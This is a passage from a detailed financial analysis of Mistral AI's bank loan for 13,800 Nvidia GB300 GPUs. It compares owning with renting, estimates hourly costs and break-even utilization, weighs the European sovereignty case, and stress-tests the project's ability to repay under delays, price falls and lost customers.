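| B300 | $10.85 | Implied market price (EconoTimes) | 28 November |
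| H100 | $2.35 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | March |

Contract prices for the GB300 are not public. SemiAnalysis sells that data to subscribers and publishes only its index for the H100, from the generation before Blackwell. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Long contracts normally cost less per hour than on-demand rental because they reduce the provider's risk of having idle machines. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure GPUs for later, according to data from the startup Silicon Data.

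### What does owning cost?

Mistral has not published what it pays for its GPUs, space or power. The estimate below uses public figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

| Item | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack | $5.04 million, or $70,000 per GPU | Near the middle of the $3.7–6.5 million that Spheron reported |
| Networking between racks, storage, installation | $10,000 per GPU | Assumed |
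| Useful life | 5 years | Assumed |
| Residual value | 10% of the total price, or $8,000 | Assumed |
| Financing | 10% a year | 8% on the 75% that Mistral borrows, 16% on its own money |
| Power | 2.1 kW per GPU | SemiAnalysis equated 50 MW with about 24,000 GB300s |
| Colocation | $150 per kW per month | Assumed |
| Electricity | $0.09 per kilowatt-hour, at a PUE of 1.30 | Assumed price; Eclairion's efficiency target |
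| Staff | 100 people at $200,000 a year | Assumed |
| Repairs, spare parts and insurance | 3% of the total price a year | Assumed |

The colocation figure is among the least certain because Eclairion's rent is not public. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* described a Texas lease under which Nscale pays the equivalent of $90 a month per kW of computing. The estimate uses a higher rent because Eclairion provides finished space, whereas Nscale also pays for construction at the Texas site. It also uses a higher electricity price than the Texas site's $0.05 per kWh.

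The cost of buying and financing a GPU, spread evenly over its life, is:

yearly capital cost = (price − residual value ÷ (1 + rate)^years) × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

With a price of $80,000, that comes to about $19,800 a year, or $2.26 for each hour. Adding the running costs gives the total:

| Cost | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Loss of value over five years | $1.64 |
| Financing | $0.62 |
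| Colocation | $0.43 |
| Repairs, spare parts and insurance | $0.27 |
| Electricity | $0.25 |
| Staff | $0.17 |
| **Total** | **$3.38** |

Networking, storage and installation account for about $0.28 of the capital cost. Payments to the banks, about $1.72 an hour for a five-year loan at the assumed 8%, go toward the capital cost, so they are not added to this total.

At these prices, 13,800 GPUs would cost $1.1 billion to buy and about $408 million a year to own and run. The rack price affects the total most. The hourly cost per GPU is $2.79 at the bottom of Spheron's price range and $4.02 at the top. If the GPUs were worth nothing after five years, the hourly cost would rise by only $0.15.

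### How busy must the GPUs be?

An owner pays for a GPU even when it is idle, while an on-demand customer pays only for the hours it uses. The two cost the same when the share of time the GPU is busy equals the hourly cost of owning divided by the hourly rental price. At the August median rental price of $8.31 an hour, for example, owning is cheaper if the GPU is busy more than 41% of the time.

The table shows this break-even point for different rental prices and useful lives, with the other assumptions unchanged.

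| Useful life | Cost of owning | Rent at $4.00 | Rent at $6.00 | Rent at $8.31 | Rent at $10.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.51 | Renting always cheaper | 75% | 54% | 43% |
| 4 years | $3.80 | 95% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| 5 years | $3.38 | 84% | 56% | 41% | 32% |
| 6 years | $3.10 | 77% | 52% | 37% | 29% |

At the prices most providers post, a company that trains models around the clock is better off owning its GPUs. At $8.31 an hour, a fully used GB300 would earn back its $80,000 price in about 15 months, before financing costs. IntuitionLabs estimated 18 to 24 months for a single H100.

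Owning the GPUs looks much riskier if they stay useful for only three years, because each hour then costs a third more. Their useful life is disputed. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, for instance, argued in September that demand for open-weight models keeps older GPUs in use longer.

To rent 13,800 GPUs, Mistral would have needed a contract of several years, because no provider would keep that many free for a customer who could leave at any time. Such contracts are typically take-or-pay, so Mistral would have paid for idle hours just as an owner does. The cost of owning should therefore be compared with the contract price rather than on-demand prices, and utilization doesn't affect that comparison.

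SemiAnalysis reported that providers usually earn a yearly return in the teens on four- or five-year contracts. Replacing the 10% financing cost in the estimate above with a return of 13% to 19% gives a contract price of $3.57 to $3.98 an hour. At those prices, Mistral would save about 5% to 15% by owning, or $24 million to $73 million a year across 13,800 GPUs.

That saving could easily disappear. A large provider may pay less for power and needs fewer engineers per GPU than a company running its first big clusters, though it may not get cheaper GPUs. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia charges its customers the same prices, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026).

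Renting would not have avoided the cost of Mistral's credit risk either. Lenders with doubts about Mistral would have charged a provider more for a loan to buy GPUs for it, and the provider would have passed at least some of that extra cost on to Mistral.

### Could Mistral have rented so many GPUs?

When Mistral announced the loan, renting a large cluster at short notice was close to impossible. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI developers find GPUs to rent, reported in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Customers had already booked all the capacity that would come online before August or September. Half of the providers it asked did not have even 64 older H100 or H200 GPUs available, and some customers were subletting parts of their clusters.

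SemiAnalysis gains from interest in the shortage because it earns money by helping buyers and selling market data, but prices support its account. Tunguz (2026) cited a spot price for the B200, a slightly older Blackwell GPU, that rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for the same GPU at AWS.

Mistral began buying GPUs for its own cloud in April 2025, well before the 2026 shortage. SemiAnalysis wrote that the rental market was competitive until late 2025, with several providers offering good prices. Mistral therefore can't have decided to own GPUs because of the shortage, although the shortage made the decision look better and may have made the banks more willing to lend.

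A long reservation would have given Mistral many of the benefits of ownership. The provider sets aside a fixed number of GPUs at a fixed price, and the customer can often influence the choice of storage and networking. But the largest AI developers dominate this part of the market, with contracts for 50 MW, 100 MW or more. By SemiAnalysis' ratio, Mistral's 13,800 GB300s need about 29 MW, including supporting equipment outside the racks. Providers prefer large contracts because filling a data center with them takes fewer salespeople, so Mistral would have had less bargaining power than its bigger rivals.

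Buyers also compete for supply. Kress said that before shipping GPUs, Nvidia checks that the customer has a data center ready and funding in place. For some customers without an investment-grade credit rating, it also checks whether anyone has committed to use the capacity. Mistral already had space and power at Eclairion's site, and a loan from seven banks would have shown that it had the funding. The loan may therefore have improved Mistral's chances of getting GPUs as well as its ability to pay for them.

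It is harder to judge whether GPUs were still scarce at the end of the year. Kress, whose company sells the chips, said in November that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch and that some customers were renewing contracts for H100-generation GPUs at up to twice the original price. Two weeks later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. In the last week of November, the B300's price fell 5.7% while the B200's rose 4.7%, according to EconoTimes.

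Both accounts may be right about different parts of the market. Elon Musk said that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links between the GPUs and falling for smaller ones without them, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Musk's companies own large clusters of this kind, so he has an interest in high rents. If he is right, the surplus matters less to Mistral, because racks of 72 linked GPUs are the scarce kind.

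### Is a long rental contract safer than a loan?

A company that rents GPUs has no bank debt, but a five-year contract can commit it to at least as much spending as a loan would. The table compares the two for 13,800 GPUs, using the estimates above and equal yearly loan payments at 8%.

| | Buying with an $830 million loan | Five-year rental contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cash needed at the start | About $275 million | $430–480 million if the provider wants 20% in advance |
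| Total payments over five years | About $2.0 billion, including running costs | $2.2–2.4 billion |
| GPUs left at the end | Worth about $110 million, as assumed | None |
| If Mistral stops paying | Banks claim mainly on the project | Provider can usually claim on the company that signed |
| If the machines break down | Mistral loses the income and pays for repairs | Provider pays for repairs and usually gives a discount |

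SemiAnalysis reported that some AI developers renting GPUs had agreed to pay more than 20% up front, which had been unusual for contracts of more than four years. With an advance payment that large, renting could have required more of Mistral's own cash than buying did.

A rental contract can also expose the parent company to more risk than a limited-recourse loan. If Mistral AI itself signed a contract to pay for every hour, the provider could claim unpaid rent from the whole company. The banks that made the loan accepted some limits on their claims. The difference is smaller if repayment depends largely on Mistral's own use of the GPUs.

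Investors would not necessarily see a rental contract as a smaller burden than a loan. Under international accounting rules, a long lease of specific machines generally appears as a liability on the customer's balance sheet, much like a loan. A contract for a quantity of computing may stay off the balance sheet if the provider can supply it from any of its machines.

The provider takes on some risks in return for its profit. It has to install the cluster, keep it running and find another use for it after five years. Shifting this work to the provider helps a company with little experience of running data centers. Mistral needed seven months to put its GB200s into production, and a customer renting them would not normally have paid rent during that time.

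### What is Mistral's argument for European control?

Mistral's public case for owning GPUs is mostly about control. When it launched its computing service in June 2025, it argued that ownership of AI infrastructure "should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies". It said many countries in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and the southern hemisphere were waiting for an alternative to American and Chinese cloud and AI providers.

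In August 2026, Mistral framed the argument around its customers. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* argued that companies and countries should control the models they use, where those models run and the computing capacity they need to expand, and should keep the value that AI creates for them. Mistral announced a coalition to secure long-term computing capacity in Europe and set a target of up to one gigawatt by 2030, more than twenty times its 44 MW.

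In October, Arthur Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Developing such models takes large clusters, so on this view Europe needs its own compute to have its own models. That doesn't mean the company developing them must own the GPUs, since Mistral trained its earlier models on rented machines.

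Some customers will not buy without this kind of control. Patrice Navarro, a partner at Clifford Chance in Paris, said customers used to ask where a provider stored their data, but now they also ask who controls the equipment and who can access it, including remotely. Clifford Chance warned investors that a project that fails such requirements may lose customers, revenue or public funding. For a French bank or ministry, a cluster that Mistral owns and runs in France is easier to approve than one that an American company runs there.

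American law is one reason for Mistral to own its GPUs instead of renting them from an American cloud company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Europe. If Mistral runs the machines itself, no American cloud company holds the data. The protection isn't absolute, because the law can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

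### Which kinds of dependence remain?

Mistral doesn't depend on a cloud provider for the GPUs it owns. A provider can raise its prices when a contract ends or give the GPUs to a bigger customer. It may also compete with Mistral, as Google does. Owning GPUs avoids the risks of relying on such a provider, as long as Mistral repays the banks and keeps its lease.

But the chips are American, and US export rules still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, including when its owner resells it abroad. A future US government could require licenses for new shipments to France or limit which customers may use the GPUs. The law firm Clifford Chance advised lenders to examine export controls when they assess these projects.

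A new export ban would probably hurt Mistral slowly. GPUs already running in Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working, whereas an American cloud provider could cut off a customer within hours if a US order required it. Ownership gives Mistral time to adapt, perhaps several years, but it would still depend on outside suppliers for spare parts, software updates and newer GPUs.

Mistral also depends on Nvidia's software and is using more of it. In October 2026, Mistral announced a joint project with Nvidia on AI for engineering that combines Mistral Large 4 with Nvidia's CUDA-X software and 3D simulation tools. Programs written for CUDA run only on Nvidia's GPUs unless engineers adapt them, so each such project makes switching to another supplier harder for Mistral.

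| Dependence | Renting from an American cloud | Owning GPUs at Eclairion's site |
|---|---|---|
| Price and renewal of the capacity | Cloud provider decides | Gone |
| US orders to the operator for data | Yes | Greatly reduced |
| US export rules on chips | Yes | Remains |
| Nvidia's GPUs and software | Usually | Remains |
| Building and electricity | Through the cloud provider | Eclairion and the French grid |
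| Lenders | None | Seven banks |

Mistral could have reduced this dependence by renting from a European provider such as Nscale, Nebius or Scaleway. That would have kept its data away from an American operator and left the debt to someone else. Avoiding US law depends mainly on the operator's nationality and only partly on ownership. Ownership adds control over renewal, access to the machines and who else may use them.

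American companies are among those users. Gide said Mistral would make capacity available to Nvidia, and Microsoft has since signed a contract for some too. Although Mistral plans to free Europe from American technology, it never promised to serve only Europeans. In 2025 it invited American and Chinese companies to use its service for their customers in Europe.

When Mistral sells GPU capacity to an American company, Europeans can't use the same GPUs at the same time, though the American company gains no control over anyone else's data. During a shortage, a large American contract could leave little capacity for the European customers on whose behalf Mistral makes its argument. The income could also help pay for more GPUs in Europe. The overall effect on European customers therefore depends on how much capacity Mistral sells to American companies and for how long, which it has not disclosed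 for this site.

Mistral is also interested in designing its own chips, which could eventually make it less dependent on Nvidia. New AI chips generally take years to design and bring into production, so they would probably have little effect on how Mistral uses the GB300s while it repays the loan. They would also still be subject to some American rules, because most advanced AI chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan and designed largely with American software.

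### How does ownership help Mistral sell compute?

Some of Mistral AI's customers rent dedicated GPUs from it and run their own software on them. Others pay to use models that Mistral operates, including open models from other developers, and choose the region where the models run. For a higher tier of service, Mistral guarantees that its models will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of outages a year, and compensates customers if they are not.

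These sales can make the cluster much cheaper for Mistral's own research. If Mistral rented out half of the 13,800 GPUs around the clock for $5 an hour each, it would earn about $302 million a year. That would leave $106 million of the $408 million yearly cost, or $1.75 an hour for each GPU it kept, about half the full hourly cost. If nobody rented the first half, each GPU Mistral used would cost it $6.75 an hour, more than the hourly price in most long contracts.

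Selling spare capacity also helps keep the GPUs busy. Mistral's own training comes in large blocks, and between them it could rent GPUs to customers who need them for a few weeks. But the best customers want capacity for years, and Mistral can't then take it back to train its next model.

Mistral could have done this without owning GPUs. SemiAnalysis described large cloud companies that rent from a specialist provider and resell the capacity to an AI developer. But a reseller needs its supplier's permission, pays the supplier's profit margin, and can't promise customers more than its own contract allows. An owner keeps that margin and decides who gets access to the machines. Mistral's customers pay extra mostly for that control over access.

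### When would renting have been better?

Renting suits a company that does not know how much compute it will need or which chips it will want. Nvidia now releases a new product every year. Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300 generation, was shipping in volume by October 2026, less than seven months after Mistral announced the loan. Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and a new generation called Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If the loan runs for five years, Mistral will still be paying for GB300s when competitors have GPUs three steps newer.

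Experienced operators also get new hardware working sooner. Kerravala reported that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the Blackwell racks. Mistral took seven months with its first GB200s. If new GPUs are in short supply, a customer of one of these companies could be training on them before Mistral finishes testing its own.

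A renter on short contracts can also cut back. If a new training method halved a company's need for compute after two years, a renter could let half of its contracts end. As an owner, Mistral would have to find other users for its idle GPUs, and on a five-year repayment schedule at 8% interest it would still owe the banks about $536 million. The price of GPU time would probably be falling too, since other developers would be using the same method, although cheaper AI could increase demand.

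Renting on short contracts could cost less than owning mainly if rental prices fall. Suppose Mistral could have rented GB300s for $5 an hour in the first year and renewed the contract each year at the market price. If that price fell by 22% a year, five years of renting would cost about the same as owning. If it fell by 30% a year, renting would be about 13% cheaper, and if it didn't fall, renting would be 48% more expensive.

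So far, GPU rents have not fallen steeply, though many investors expected them to. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts in 2026 at the prices they had agreed two or three years earlier. A single surplus in November is too little evidence of a lasting change, but rents can move quickly. According to Tunguz, the B200 rented for much more than the older H200 when it launched in September 2025, but two months later the gap was only $0.28 an hour.

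These advantages come with short contracts. A five-year rental contract without a right to upgrade would have tied Mistral to one generation of GPUs for as long as the loan might. In early 2026, short contracts for thousands of linked GPUs were the hardest kind to get, so Mistral's practical alternative to the loan was probably a long rental contract, which would have cost slightly more but left the technical work to a provider.

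Mistral AI's sales page offers customers GPUs "without sourcing, building, or operating the hardware yourself". Renting suits a bank that needs a few hundred GPUs, because it would struggle to keep its own busy or hire people to run them. A company that trains large models has steadier work for its GPUs. It can own enough for that work and rent more when it needs them for a few months, which takes less debt than buying enough for its busiest week.

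## What would repay the loan, and what could prevent it?

The banks expect to be repaid from what Mistral and other customers pay to use the 13,800 GPUs. One of those customers is Nvidia, which makes the GPUs and owns shares in Mistral. Neither company has disclosed how much capacity Nvidia will use or what it will pay. On the estimates below, the project could lose about a fifth of its expected revenue and still make its loan payments. A 30% fall in rental prices would leave it short unless customers had signed long contracts at fixed prices.

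### Who pays to use the GPUs?

Gide wrote that the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel would "notably be made available to Nvidia in relation to the Nvidia Blackwell Architecture". The size, length, price and purpose of this arrangement are undisclosed. Gide is a French firm, so "notably" probably translates *notamment*, which can mean "among others". Nvidia may be one of several users, and not necessarily the largest.

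Nvidia might rent the GPUs from Mistral for its own engineers, as it does from Lambda, or it might only bring in other customers. In an earlier post on France's AI strategy, Nvidia listed Mistral among the companies planning to join DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace that gives startups and developers access to computing capacity. If Gide meant this arrangement, those startups and developers would rent the GPUs, and Nvidia might not have promised to pay for anything. A lender would value a rental agreement with Nvidia itself far more.

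Mistral will use some of the GPUs itself. When a customer pays Mistral for answers from a model running on them, part of that money pays for GPU time, although Mistral receives it as software revenue.

The largest outside contracts came after the loan and are mainly for newer machines. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin) reported in July that Microsoft would spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure. The companies' joint statement, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, described the capacity as Mistral's "expanded" GPU infrastructure. *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal* (Tolomia, 2026) added that Mistral was expanding it with thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after the GB300. But according to Dastin, Microsoft's customers will also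 be able to develop software in Mistral's data centers in France, so some of the money could be for use of the GPUs that the banks financed.

In August five organizations bought what Mistral calls European Compute Units, which they can exchange for GPU capacity once Mistral has built it. They committed for around five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026). Mistral has not published the amount of capacity, its price or the delivery dates.

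| Customer | What is known | Would it help repay this loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Will have access to capacity at the site | Yes, if Nvidia itself pays rent |
| Mistral | Trains and runs its own models there | Yes, if it pays the project for GPU time |
| Microsoft | Will spend billions on European capacity | Perhaps a little; mostly newer GPUs |
| ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts, CMA CGM | Committed for about five years | Not directly; Mistral has yet to build the capacity |
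| Other GPU customers | First ones arrived in March 2026 | Yes, when they use the financed GPUs |

In March, the banks could not have counted on the Microsoft contract or the Compute Units. They may have seen other contracts that are still private, but the Nvidia arrangement is the only one the lawyers mentioned.

### How much do the GPUs have to earn?

The earlier estimate of ownership costs put rent, electricity, repairs, insurance and staff at $1.12 an hour for each GPU, or about $135 million a year for all 13,800. Payments on a five-year loan at 8% would add $208 million a year. The project therefore has to earn about $343 million a year before Mistral gets anything back on its own investment. If customers pay for 90% of the available hours, that comes to $3.16 per paid GPU hour.

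If the average price were $4.00, revenue would be $435 million, and $300 million would remain after running costs. That is 1.44 times the loan payments, slightly above the 1.35 to 1.40 in some of CoreWeave's loan agreements. After the loan payments, the project would have a cushion of $92 million, or 21% of revenue.

These figures describe a hypothetical project that a cautious bank might have accepted. Mistral's real prices and costs could be quite different, but the cushion is unlikely to be much larger, because an owner with more cash to spare would usually borrow more.

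### Why isn't Mistral's revenue enough to judge the loan?

Mistral's sales have grown quickly. The Next Web reported on the day of the loan that annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and that Mistral was aiming for $1 billion by the end of 2026. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's recurring sales by 12, so it measures the current pace of sales. Mistral had not received $400 million over the previous year.

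To reach its target on time, Mistral had to grow by nearly 10% a month from February. It had averaged about 28% a month over the year before, so the target was plausible. It is unclear whether Mistral is on course, because when it announced a €3 billion share sale in September, it gave the number of its large customers but no revenue figure.

Mistral says the first outside customers joined its cloud in March, so very little of the February revenue can have come from renting out its own GPUs. Many of its software customers run the models on their own machines, so they don't need the cluster.

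Mistral also employs hundreds of people, pays for research and has rented GPUs from several cloud providers. The $343 million that the project needs each year equals 86% of the company's recurring revenue in February, so existing sales could not have covered both the whole cluster and Mistral's other expenses. At $1 billion of recurring revenue, the share would be 34%.

Growth at the parent company would still help the banks. With more software customers, Mistral would need more GPUs for inference and could pay the project for them more reliably. But the project would receive that money only if Mistral had agreed to pay it. If the contract lets Mistral use the GPUs without paying a fixed amount, its software business could grow while the project struggled to repay the banks.

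### Does it matter that Nvidia has several roles?

Nvidia supplies the GPUs, owns shares in Mistral and will have access to part of the cluster. It bought more shares in September, when Mistral raised €3 billion. Nvidia can therefore invest in Mistral, pay it to use the GPUs, and get some of that money back as GPU sales.

The financing in this case is only partly circular, because the banks put up much of the money for the GPUs. Nvidia has since begun to help buyers borrow. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with investment firms and banks for financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Those agreements are not connected to Mistral's loan, but they give Nvidia another role in financing demand for its own products.

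Critics argue that such circular deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is. If a supplier pays its customers to buy, its sales are a poor measure of how many people want AI services at a price that covers the cost. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

Several of Mistral's other customers are also shareholders. Microsoft is one, although it took no new stake with its July contract. ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion share sale in 2025 and then bought Compute Units. The Next Web argued that an order from an investor is weaker evidence about the open market than an order from a customer with no stake.

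The banks are concerned more narrowly with whether each customer must pay and can afford to. If Nvidia had promised to rent 40% of the GPUs around the clock at $4 an hour each, it would pay about $193 million a year, more than half of what the project needs. Nvidia could easily afford that. Its reasons for signing wouldn't matter to the banks while the contract lasted, and the loan would be safer than one that relied on dozens of startups with no ties to Nvidia.

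The objection matters more once the contract ends. If Nvidia signed for two years, the banks would still be owed about $536 million when it left, and repayment would depend on other customers paying a similar price for the GPUs. A slump in AI spending would reduce Nvidia's sales, other companies' demand for GPUs and the machines' resale value at the same time. Nvidia could probably still pay for a few thousand GPUs, but it would have less reason to renew.

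A circular contract can be good security for a lender even if it is poor evidence of demand. Its value to the banks depends on how long it lasts and whether Nvidia can cancel it. Neither term is public. If Nvidia only offers the GPUs to others through its marketplace, the banks may have no such protection.

### How fast do GPUs lose value?

Companies disagree about how long they will use their servers. In its accounts, a company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. In 2025 CoreWeave used six years, Meta five and a half, and Nebius four. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five that year, citing the faster pace of AI development.

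Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were spreading the cost of their Nvidia hardware over too many years. This lowers the yearly cost in their accounts and makes their profits look higher. Nvidia releases better products every year or two, and Burry thought the old ones would lose their economic value within two or three years. Nvidia's Colette Kress defended the longer periods that month, saying that customers were still fully using the A100, a GPU from 2020. Nvidia benefits from this view because buyers will pay more for a machine they expect to keep longer.

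Rental prices have supported each side at different times. In 2023, when H100s were scarce, they cost about $8 an hour on demand. By late 2024, some providers charged around $2. In March 2025, Jensen Huang joked that once Blackwell GPUs shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. But the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, when Blackwell was already on the market.

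The first fall in prices is a serious warning for lenders because it took less than two years and was caused by supply, not by any fault in the chips. The later rise shows that a newer generation does not automatically make the old one worthless. Neither change reliably predicts prices for the GB300, which went into service during a shortage and will face several successors.

Resale prices are less informative because large sales of used GPUs are usually private and GB300 racks are too new to have a second-hand market.

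Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "useful". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argued that lenders should ask whether customers will pay for the capacity when the first contracts end, not just whether the equipment switches on. At 90% paid use, the GB300s in this example cover their running costs at about $1.24 an hour but need $3.16 to repay the loan as well. At any price in between, Kress could correctly say the GPUs were still in use while the banks were losing money.

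The next table compares each GPU's value with the debt on it. It assumes that each GPU cost $80,000, including its share of networking and installation, and that its value falls evenly from that amount to zero over three to six years.

| End of year | Still owed per GPU | Value, 6-year life | 5-year life | 4-year life | 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49,900 | $66,700 | $64,000 | $60,000 | $53,300 |
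| 2 | $38,800 | $53,300 | $48,000 | $40,000 | $26,700 |
| 3 | $26,900 | $40,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $13,900 | $26,700 | $16,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $0 | $13,300 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a life of five or six years, the GPUs are always worth more than the debt. With a life of four years, the debt exceeds their value from the third year, and with a life of three years, from the second. The real margin is smaller, because a buyer would not pay for the original installation and prices rarely fall evenly. If the banks expected a life of four years or less, they should have asked for a shorter loan or for Mistral to put in more of its own money.

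Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs could lower the value of the GB300s sooner. Each Nvidia generation does more work with the same electricity, so once Mistral is using the site's fixed supply of 44 MW, every GB300 takes up power that could run a newer GPU. Mistral will also offer Vera Rubin to its own customers, and those who train the largest models will probably prefer it.

Older GPUs can still handle inference and smaller training jobs, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted, if the price is low enough to offset their higher power use. The site's electricity supply will keep its value when the hardware needs replacing, but Eclairion would get most of that benefit.

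### What would a delay, a price fall or a lost customer do?

The stress test below starts from the $4.00 price and 90% paid use described above. It assumes that the largest customer provides 40% of revenue and, if it leaves, is not replaced for a year. Running costs stay the same in every case, which is slightly pessimistic because idle GPUs use less electricity. The delay affects only the first year of payments.

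| Case | Revenue | Left after running costs | Ratio to loan payments | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected year | $435m | $300m | 1.44 | +$92m |
| Six-month delay | $218m | $82m | 0.40 | −$126m |
| Rental prices fall 30% | $305m | $169m | 0.81 | −$39m |
| Largest customer leaves | $261m | $126m | 0.60 | −$82m |
| Prices fall and customer leaves | $183m | $47m | 0.23 | −$161m |
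| All three in the first year | $91m | −$44m | Below zero | −$252m |

A delay causes the largest shortfall of the three, but it is the easiest for lenders to handle. If the banks moved every payment back by six months and added the interest to the debt, Mistral would owe about $863 million and pay $216 million a year. The ratio would be 1.39 once the cluster was running. The slow start of the GB200s gave the banks good reason to allow for such a delay in the repayment schedule.

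Lower rental prices do less damage in the first year but could last much longer. A reserve of six months' loan payments, about $104 million, would cover the annual shortfall of $39 million for more than two and a half years. Fixed-price contracts would help more. If they covered 60% of revenue, a 30% fall in rental prices would affect only the remaining 40%, and the ratio would be 1.19.

If the largest customer leaves, repayment depends on how quickly Mistral finds another. A replacement at the same price after six months would leave the project with 1.02 times its loan payments, just enough to avoid using the reserve. Finding one would have been easier in July, when several AI developers had started selling compute as advanced chips became scarce, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026). But those developers compete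 with Mistral for customers, and in a surplus they would all cut prices.

Mistral, which runs the cluster, could well be its largest customer too. If Mistral failed, new tenants would hesitate to sign until another operator took over, so six months might be too optimistic.

Electricity is a smaller risk. It makes up about $30 million of the yearly running costs, and if its price doubled, the ratio would fall from 1.44 to 1.30. Mistral could pass the increase on, but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warned that customers may then leave for cheaper capacity.

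### Who would lose money first?

Mistral would lose first, because the banks get paid before it does. In a mild downturn, it would receive less than the $92 million a year it expected. After that, the project would spend its reserve, and only a longer or deeper problem would force Mistral to choose between adding money and giving up the GPUs.

If the price fall and the loss of the largest customer both came at the start of the third year, the project would have $47 million left after running costs and $104 million in reserve, but it would owe the banks $208 million. Mistral could cover the $57 million shortfall. If its only obligation was to the project company, it could refuse, but it would lose the GPUs and most or all of the roughly $275 million it had put in at the start.

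The banks would still be owed about $427 million, or $31,000 per GPU. If they sold the machines for $20,000 per GPU after costs, they would receive $276 million and lose $151 million, or about $22 million per bank if split equally. Any guarantee from Mistral would reduce the loss. At $40,000 per GPU, the banks would recover everything and about $125 million would be left for the project's other creditors and its owner.

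Mistral would have reason to pay the $57 million to protect its reputation and keep GPUs it needs. If rental prices fell, keeping the GPUs would matter less, because Mistral could rent similar machines elsewhere for less. That is also when the banks would be most likely to need Mistral's support, so the undisclosed limits on recourse matter a great deal to them, even though Mistral now has far more cash than it did in March.

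### How does the loan fit into wider concern about AI debt?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that the growing links between lenders, investors and AI companies made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. Uncertainty about future AI earnings had already made asset prices more volatile.

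Much bigger companies account for most AI financing. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank put these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. Mistral's loan equals about 0.3% of the 2026 bonds and 0.02% of the $4 trillion.

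Mistral's loan has, on a small scale, some of the features that worry the Bank. The contracts are private, a supplier is also a shareholder and customer, and two of the lenders own shares in the borrower. The Bank also said that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies can meet future payments. That concern applies less to Mistral, whose loan would normally appear in the group's consolidated accounts.

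European banks as a group could probably absorb a shock. In May the European Central Bank estimated that a fall in AI and private credit markets would cost euro area banks at most 1.3% of their capital, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. Pension funds could lose 5% to 6% of their assets. The estimate for banks was low partly because they are first in line for repayment when they lend to private credit funds. It is less relevant to a loan like Mistral's, in which the banks lent directly to a GPU project and only the owner's money would absorb losses before theirs.

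Even a total loss on Mistral's loan would be small for banks of this size. A downturn in the AI market would affect the loan much more than a default would affect the market. If several GPU owners defaulted at once, their lenders would try to sell or rent out similar machines to the same few buyers, and the $20,000 per GPU in the example above could be too high.

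## Why borrow instead of selling shares, and what has Mistral done since?

If Mistral had sold €722 million of new shares at its last valuation before the loan, the buyers would have owned about 5.8% of the company. Borrowing avoided that, but in September 2026 Mistral announced a €3 billion share sale, more than four times the size of the loan. It plans to fund later sites with a mix of shareholders' money, loans and long-term commitments from customers.

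### What would the shares have cost?

When a company sells new shares, the buyers' stake is the money they put in divided by the company's value including that money:

new investors' stake = money raised ÷ (valuation before the sale + money raised)

Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025 and at just over €21 billion a year later. The table applies the formula to the €722 million that Laurent reported. It includes an assumed valuation of €15 billion, because investors might have paid more in March 2026 than six months earlier.

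| Valuation before the sale | New investors' stake | An existing 10% stake becomes |
|---|---|---|
| €11.7 billion (September 2025) | 5.8% | 9.42% |
| €15 billion (assumed) | 4.6% | 9.54% |
| €21 billion (September 2026) | 3.3% | 9.67% |

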